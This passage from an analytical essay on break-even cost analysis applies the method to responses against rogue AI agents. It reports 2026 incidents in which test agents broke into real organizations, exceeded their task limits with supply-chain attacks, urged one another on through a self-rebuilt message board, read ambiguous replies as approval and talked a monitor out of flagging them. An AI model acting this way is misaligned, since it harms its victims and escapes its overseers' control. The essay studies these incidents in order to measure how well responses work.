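The main objection to break-even analysis is that a large enough assumed loss, L, can justify almost anything. If someone claims that an attack could cost $1 trillion, a $10 million programme breaks even if it lowers the attack's probability by just 1 in 100,000. Nobody can estimate probabilities precisely enough to show that the programme fails this test. Agencies that want larger budgets therefore have an incentive to assume larger losses.

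One reply is to compare the required reduction with the probability of the loss before the action. The hospital operation needs a reduction of 0.4 percentage points, which would be 40% of the risk if the attack had a 1% chance of happening. If the chance was only 0.3%, the operation wouldn't pay for itself even by removing the risk completely. Mueller and Stewart similarly complain that officials dwell on the worst case and neglect how unlikely it is.

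This reply works only if somebody can estimate the starting probability. For ordinary ransomware, records of past attacks help, and mandatory reporting would improve them. But a U.S. rule that would require companies in critical industries to report cyber incidents was still a proposal in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Health, Auto Sectors Call for Limits on Cyber Reporting Rule* (2026). No such records exist for a disaster that has never happened, so the test can at best rule out actions that, to be justified, would have to remove more risk than anybody believes exists.

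Comparing actions with each other also helps. If ten programmes all pass because they share the same enormous L, the official can drop L and rank them by how much each lowers the probability per dollar. An exaggerated loss does not change that ranking.

When L is very large, an analyst who counts tiny reductions in risk also has to count any tiny increases the action might cause. If the chance of provoking criminals raises the probability of the $1 trillion attack by 1 in 100,000, a takedown's expected cost rises by $10 million, as much as the programme itself costs.

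An analyst should still include very large losses. A count of past ransoms gives no weight to an attack that closes dozens of hospitals at once, even though preventing one such attack might be worth more than everything else a police unit does. The analyst could show the result with and without the extreme case, so that the official can see whether the decision depends on it.

### Whether anyone rewards prevention

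Voters may not reward an action even when it is well worth its cost. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared natural disasters, government spending and votes for president across U.S. counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. The paper estimated that $1 of preparedness spending was worth about $15 in avoided future damage.

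On those figures, a government that moved $10 million from relief to preparedness would avert about $150 million of damage but could expect to lose votes. Healy and Malhotra argue that this leads governments to spend too little on preparedness. The $15 is itself an estimate of averted harm, and it is an average, so the next dollar may avert less if governments have already done the most useful work.

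Election results don't show why people voted as they did. One possible explanation is that people who receive relief know who sent it, while a family whose house didn't flood may not know that a levee protected it. Another is that voters who have never been through a disaster don't take the risk seriously. According to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), a later study in *Political Behavior* found little support for the second explanation and suggested that opposition to preparedness spending came from missing information or misconceptions. The study examined opinions rather than votes, so it wasn't a replication.

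Whether the estimated harm averted justifies an operation's cost is a separate question from whether the public will support it. Officials can easily confuse the two, because the results that look best at a press conference are often poor measures of harm averted. Officials announcing the Qakbot takedown reported the value of the seizure to the nearest hundred thousand dollars but did not estimate how many attacks they had prevented. The UK's cheap adverts against DDoS-for-hire services may have worked well, but they produced no arrests or seized servers to announce.

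A police unit that needs public support to keep its budget may favour raids over cheaper work that averts more harm. If a lack of information is also why people undervalue cybercrime prevention, the unit might gain more support by explaining how this work protects people than by announcing a larger estimate of the harm averted.

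## Whether responders to rogue AI could count what they prevent

Officials responding to rogue AI agents would also have to weigh the harm they avert against the cost of responding. Some of the most detailed records they could use date from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each found that agents in their own cybersecurity tests had attacked real organizations.

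### What the 2026 records count

The largest attack was on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately had been communicating through an improvised message board since May 2026, and in July some of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI let investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, read the agents' transcripts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files on the board between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

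These numbers measure activity rather than harm. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The same number of agents could have done far more damage if they had been trying to, so a loss per agent calculated from this attack wouldn't apply to destructive agents.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs from its own tests, where a run is one attempt by an agent at a task. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of three organizations in six of those runs. In one run, an agent published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In four others, agents got into a company's database with several hundred rows of real data.

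AISI deliberately gave its agents access to the live internet. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, 10 of which included unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into open-source software, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, so the dollar loss from the 19 actions may be close to zero.

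The main known drawback of the responses is lost time. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. AISI shut down every run within an hour of the alert and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models.

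OpenAI wrote that its response came at "significant cost" but gave no sum. An outsider could start by estimating the cost of idle computers. Suppose a 14-day pause affects machines that cost $5 million a day. The idle time would cost $70 million if none of the machines were used, but $28 million if 60% of them did other useful work.

Some of the spending would have happened anyway. OpenAI tightened its controls partly because of the capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, a model it was preparing to release. Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, but Gizmodo reports that this began in early April, more than three months before the disclosures. Attributing all of those engineers' salaries to the July incidents would overstate the cost of the response.

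Later incidents are no easier to use. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Two months later, an AI-powered attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. On the fifth day, millions of benefit claimants still couldn't reach many of its online services, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The harm was much more visible than what AISI's agents caused, but the government had not said who was behind the attack. If criminals carried it out with an AI tool, it belongs in a baseline for cybercrime rather than one for rogue agents.

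### How rogue agents differ from botnets

Qakbot's ransoms make a usable baseline because the group's methods and tools changed little over the 18 months they cover. AI agents change too quickly for their past harm to serve as a baseline. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

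An analyst who had projected a baseline from Sol's results would have expected no break-ins. Zero Energy had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the test can't show how often agents would break into a real company. But it suggests that a baseline could go out of date within months. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

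Statistical comparisons also need many similar events. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, but these include both faked results and escapes from test environments. Botnet takedowns are few and varied too, though a single botnet produces months of similar crimes. Counting the actions or agents within an AI incident makes the evidence look larger than it is. Most of AISI's 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were sharing discoveries and requests, so for statistical purposes they are closer to one event than to 700.

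Victims may be easier to identify than in ordinary cybercrime if the agents' developer still has the transcripts. Anthropic was able to work out whom to contact from the transcripts. The two organizations it reached in July hadn't noticed the break-ins, so a count of victims' complaints would have missed both.

Even so, the count depends on how thoroughly someone searches. The office of U.S. Rep. Casar complained to Anthropic that the earliest of the three incidents had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic's search had also missed some transcripts, which included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A plot of incidents by date of discovery would show a sudden outbreak in July and August, much as the sinkhole counts for Avalanche jumped when defenders acquired another domain.

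Agents can also adapt faster than the people who run botnets. Emotet was gone for ten months, long enough to measure a fall in harm. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the system that hosted the agents' message board, incidentally erasing the board. By 8 July, the day OpenAI reported the rebuild complete, the agents had a new board, and more than 50 of them posted on it within a few hours, according to Greenblatt (2026). An analyst with weekly data would probably not notice the interruption.

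In all three sets of tests, people could stop the agents by ending the runs. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published by METR in 2024, described agents that would be harder to stop because they earn money, for example through email fraud, and spend it on computing power to run more copies of themselves. If that happened, the number of agents could grow month by month, and an analyst would need something closer to an epidemic model than a flat monthly baseline.

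### Rerunning the agent

Because a rogue agent is software, anyone with a copy can run it repeatedly from the same starting point and change one thing at a time. For an analyst, this is a big advantage over studying people, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment, which is Holland's fundamental problem of causal inference.

After its incidents, Anthropic restarted its models partway through the transcripts and edited the information they saw. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, but stronger hints that its surroundings were real barely changed its behavior. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

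The reruns also show how much the outcome of a single incident can depend on luck. In the original incident, one of Anthropic's internal research models stopped attacking after it concluded that its target was real. When Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack. An analyst who relied only on the original incident would underestimate the harm to expect from that model.

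Responders could estimate a baseline in the same way. Suppose they stop an agent, then restart 100 copies of it in a simulated network from where it left off. If 40 of the copies each break into one more system and the other 60 break into none, stopping the original averted 0.4 break-ins on average.

AISI published rates of roughly this kind in September 2026, though for whole runs. It counted how often OpenAI's models carried out a supply-chain attack that their task didn't allow. In such an attack, malicious code is slipped into software that other people install. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. In 1,000 runs under the same conditions, we would expect 292 attacks from Astra and 63 from Sol, so using Sol instead would avert 229.

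The sample may have been small. If AISI gave each model 48 runs, which would fit both percentages, Astra attacked in 14 and Sol in three. With so few runs, Astra's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 43%, and Sol's from about 2% to 17%.

A larger uncertainty is whether the rates apply outside the test, for which AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. On a different test, which OpenAI designed after the Hugging Face attack, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. If Astra's supply-chain attacks fell by the same factor, the 292 would become about three.

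Astra also often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A human supervisor would presumably have said no in at least some of those cases, which would have lowered the rate.

Models may also recognize that they are being tested. AISI considers this the main limitation of its results, and it could bias them in either direction. A model that treats its environment as fake may attack more freely than it would in reality, or it may behave better because it expects to be graded. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result means for the real world.

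One rough check on the simulated rate is GPT-5.6 Sol's record on the live internet at AISI, where it acted without authorization in one of its 35 runs, or about 3%. If its true rate were the simulated 6.3%, it would do so in at most one of 35 runs about a third of the time, so the two results are compatible. They measure slightly different things, because the live count includes any unsanctioned action and the simulated count includes only completed attacks.

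Other simulations have ranked the two models the opposite way. OpenAI concluded that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 simulated tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. So replacing Astra with Sol would reduce harm according to AISI's test but increase it according to OpenAI's. Both could be right, because the tasks were different. A responder needs the rate for tasks like the ones the rogue agents are doing.

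Even a reliable rate is only one part of an estimate:

harm averted = runs × fall in the attack rate × chance that an attack succeeds × loss from each success

A company knows how many runs its own agents make, but perhaps nobody knows how many runs escaped agents make. The chance of success depends on people such as the maintainer who turned down the malicious code at AISI. The loss figure has to come from real victims.

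Rerunning one agent at a time also misses how the agents influence each other. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent hesitated to run unauthorized code until another posted a message telling it to go ahead. If the first agent had been restarted alone, it might have given up. To estimate what 700 cooperating agents would have done next, OpenAI would have to restart the whole group with a convincing copy of Hugging Face.

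Replaying an incident through a monitor is easier, because the agent's actions are already on record and the only unknown is whether the monitor flags them. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved that system using what it learned from its investigation, so this is a weak test. Anthropic's live blocking monitors also reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, but another type of monitor missed Mythos 5's attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Testing the monitors on incidents their designers have never seen would be fairer.

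### A response designed to be measured

Responders could learn much more from an emergency if they planned for it, though they would respond somewhat more slowly. Suppose 10,000 rogue agents are running on hacked computers in 2,000 company networks, and each does $3,000 of harm a month, or about $100 a day.

Before acting, the responders record how many agents they can find, how fast the number is changing and what they expect over the next three months if nobody intervenes. Spending one more day on this lets the agents do another $1 million of harm. A team that already updates such a forecast every week can avoid most of that delay. The responders should also keep copies of some agents, because they can't rerun one they have deleted, but only a few, because copying might take minutes or hours per machine.

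Next, the responders clean a randomly chosen half of the networks at once and the rest three days later. Suppose that by then 85% of the agents in the first half have gone, and 5% of those in the second half have stopped by themselves. The clean-up has therefore stopped 80% of the agents in the first half. Delaying the second half lets up to 5,000 agents run for three extra days, which costs at most $1.5 million.

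That is acceptable if the agents are sending spam, but not if they are inside a hospital's network. Responders should clean the networks of hospitals, power companies and similar organizations immediately and leave them out of the draw, so the 80% would apply only to the others. Some alerts leave no time for a draw. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It could still log every alert and work out later how many pauses were necessary.

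Agents that move between networks can also distort the comparison. Suppose two groups of networks have 1,000 agents each. Responders remove 800 agents from the first group, but 300 of those restart in the second. The first group now has 200 agents and the second has 1,300, so comparing them suggests that the clean-up removed 1,100. In fact, the total fell by 500, from 2,000 to 1,500. Responders should track the total as well as the difference. If agents rarely move between hosting companies, responders could also assign whole companies to the groups at random. A shorter gap between the two rounds would give agents less time to move or warn each other, but would also give responders less data.

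Responders also need to log the victims they notify, recording the date, whether the victim had already noticed, what it has lost and what it spent on repairs. The log should start from the agents' own records wherever those exist, since Anthropic's experience suggests that many victims won't come forward. At ten minutes per entry, logging 2,000 victims would take about 330 hours of staff time. Separate staff could do this without delaying the clean-up, but notifying victims is also urgent. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and notified the organizations on 27 July.

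Finally, someone outside the response should evaluate it. The METR and Redwood investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received about 1,300 transcripts, but their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned fixes, so they could describe the attack but not estimate what the response achieved. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives wider access and runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend it. METR also wants outside experts to be able to run the models. They would need to do so to check a baseline built by rerunning them.

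An evaluator whose contract and access were arranged beforehand would hardly slow the response. Negotiating terms during an emergency could take days. Either way, the findings will probably arrive weeks later, when they can only improve the next response.

### $36 million averted for $500 million

Suppose everything in this plan works. The clean-up stops 8,000 of the 10,000 agents for three months, but new agents replace half of those. The harm averted is:

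4,000 agents × $3,000 a month × 3 months = $36 million

The response cost $500 million, including the losses of companies that had to disconnect their systems. On these numbers, it cost almost 14 times as much as the harm it measurably averted. More favourable assumptions narrow the gap but don't close it:

| Assumption | Harm averted |
|---|---|
| As above | $36 million |
| No new agents replace the 8,000 | $72 million |
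| No replacements, and the 8,000 stay stopped for a year | $288 million |
| As above, but each agent does $30,000 of harm a month | $360 million |

Growth could greatly change the answer. If the number of agents would otherwise double every month, they would do $30 million of harm in the first month, $60 million in the second and $1.89 billion over six months. Removing 40% of them at the start would avert about $756 million of that total, even if the rest kept doubling every month.

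Responders can at least try to measure growth. A population that doubles every month rises from 10,000 to about 11,750 in a week, a large enough change to notice. But responders would need to search equally hard throughout the week, or better detection would look like growth.

If the population isn't growing, the remaining $464 million has to come from something bigger, such as a small chance that the agents cause a catastrophe. Put the loss from that catastrophe at $1 trillion. By break-even analysis, the response pays for itself if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by:

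$464 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.046 percentage points

That is about 1 in 2,150, and no count could confirm it. If the response lowered the probability from 0.1% to 0.054%, an analyst would need about 57,000 similar emergencies with the response and another 57,000 without it to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting the difference. Simulations could supply that many cases, but nobody could test their accuracy, because they would have to imitate how banks, power grids and governments behave in a disaster that has never happened.

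### Whether to spend the $500 million anyway

The response may need to remove only a small part of the risk. If officials believe the agents have a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe, it has to remove less than a twentieth of that risk. That seems achievable for an operation that stops 80% of the agents, even for just three months.

Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because the most convincing evidence that rogue agents can cause a trillion-dollar loss would be the loss itself. Cotra, one of the outside investigators, argued on Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. AISI, whose incident caused no known harm, still wrote that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. An unnecessary clean-up is also easier to undo than a catastrophe, since companies can reconnect their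 systems.

One objection is that nobody has measured either the 1% probability or the $1 trillion loss. If the loss were $100 billion instead, the response would have to lower the probability by 0.46 percentage points, almost half of the assumed risk. The 2026 incidents are weak evidence for either number because they happened under unusual conditions. For example, AISI was running models with the safety filters turned off (Willison, 2026).

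The same argument would also justify the next response and the one after that, but the reductions can't add up to more than the total risk. If that risk is 1% a year, at most 21 responses of this size could break even in a year, even if together they removed almost all of it. An official who has already approved 30 that year must have overestimated what some of them achieved, or underestimated the risk.

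Like a botnet takedown, a response to rogue AI could raise the risk it is meant to lower. For example, disconnecting thousands of company systems could shut down tools that defenders rely on.

These objections are stronger for larger responses. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer, of the think tank RAND, considered shutting down the internet worldwide, disabling electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, and using specialized AI tools against the rogue AI. If a shutdown cost, say, $100 billion, it would have to lower the probability of the trillion-dollar loss by at least 10 percentage points to break even, so officials would have to believe that a catastrophe was already fairly likely.

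Officials responding to the 10,000 agents could clean only some of the 2,000 networks. Suppose 500 of them belong to hospitals, banks and power companies, and cleaning just those costs a quarter as much as the full response and averts a quarter of the everyday harm. The cost is then $125 million, the measurable benefit is $9 million, and the required reduction in probability falls to about 0.012 percentage points. Most of the catastrophic risk probably comes from those 500 networks, so cleaning them is much easier to justify than cleaning the other 1,500.
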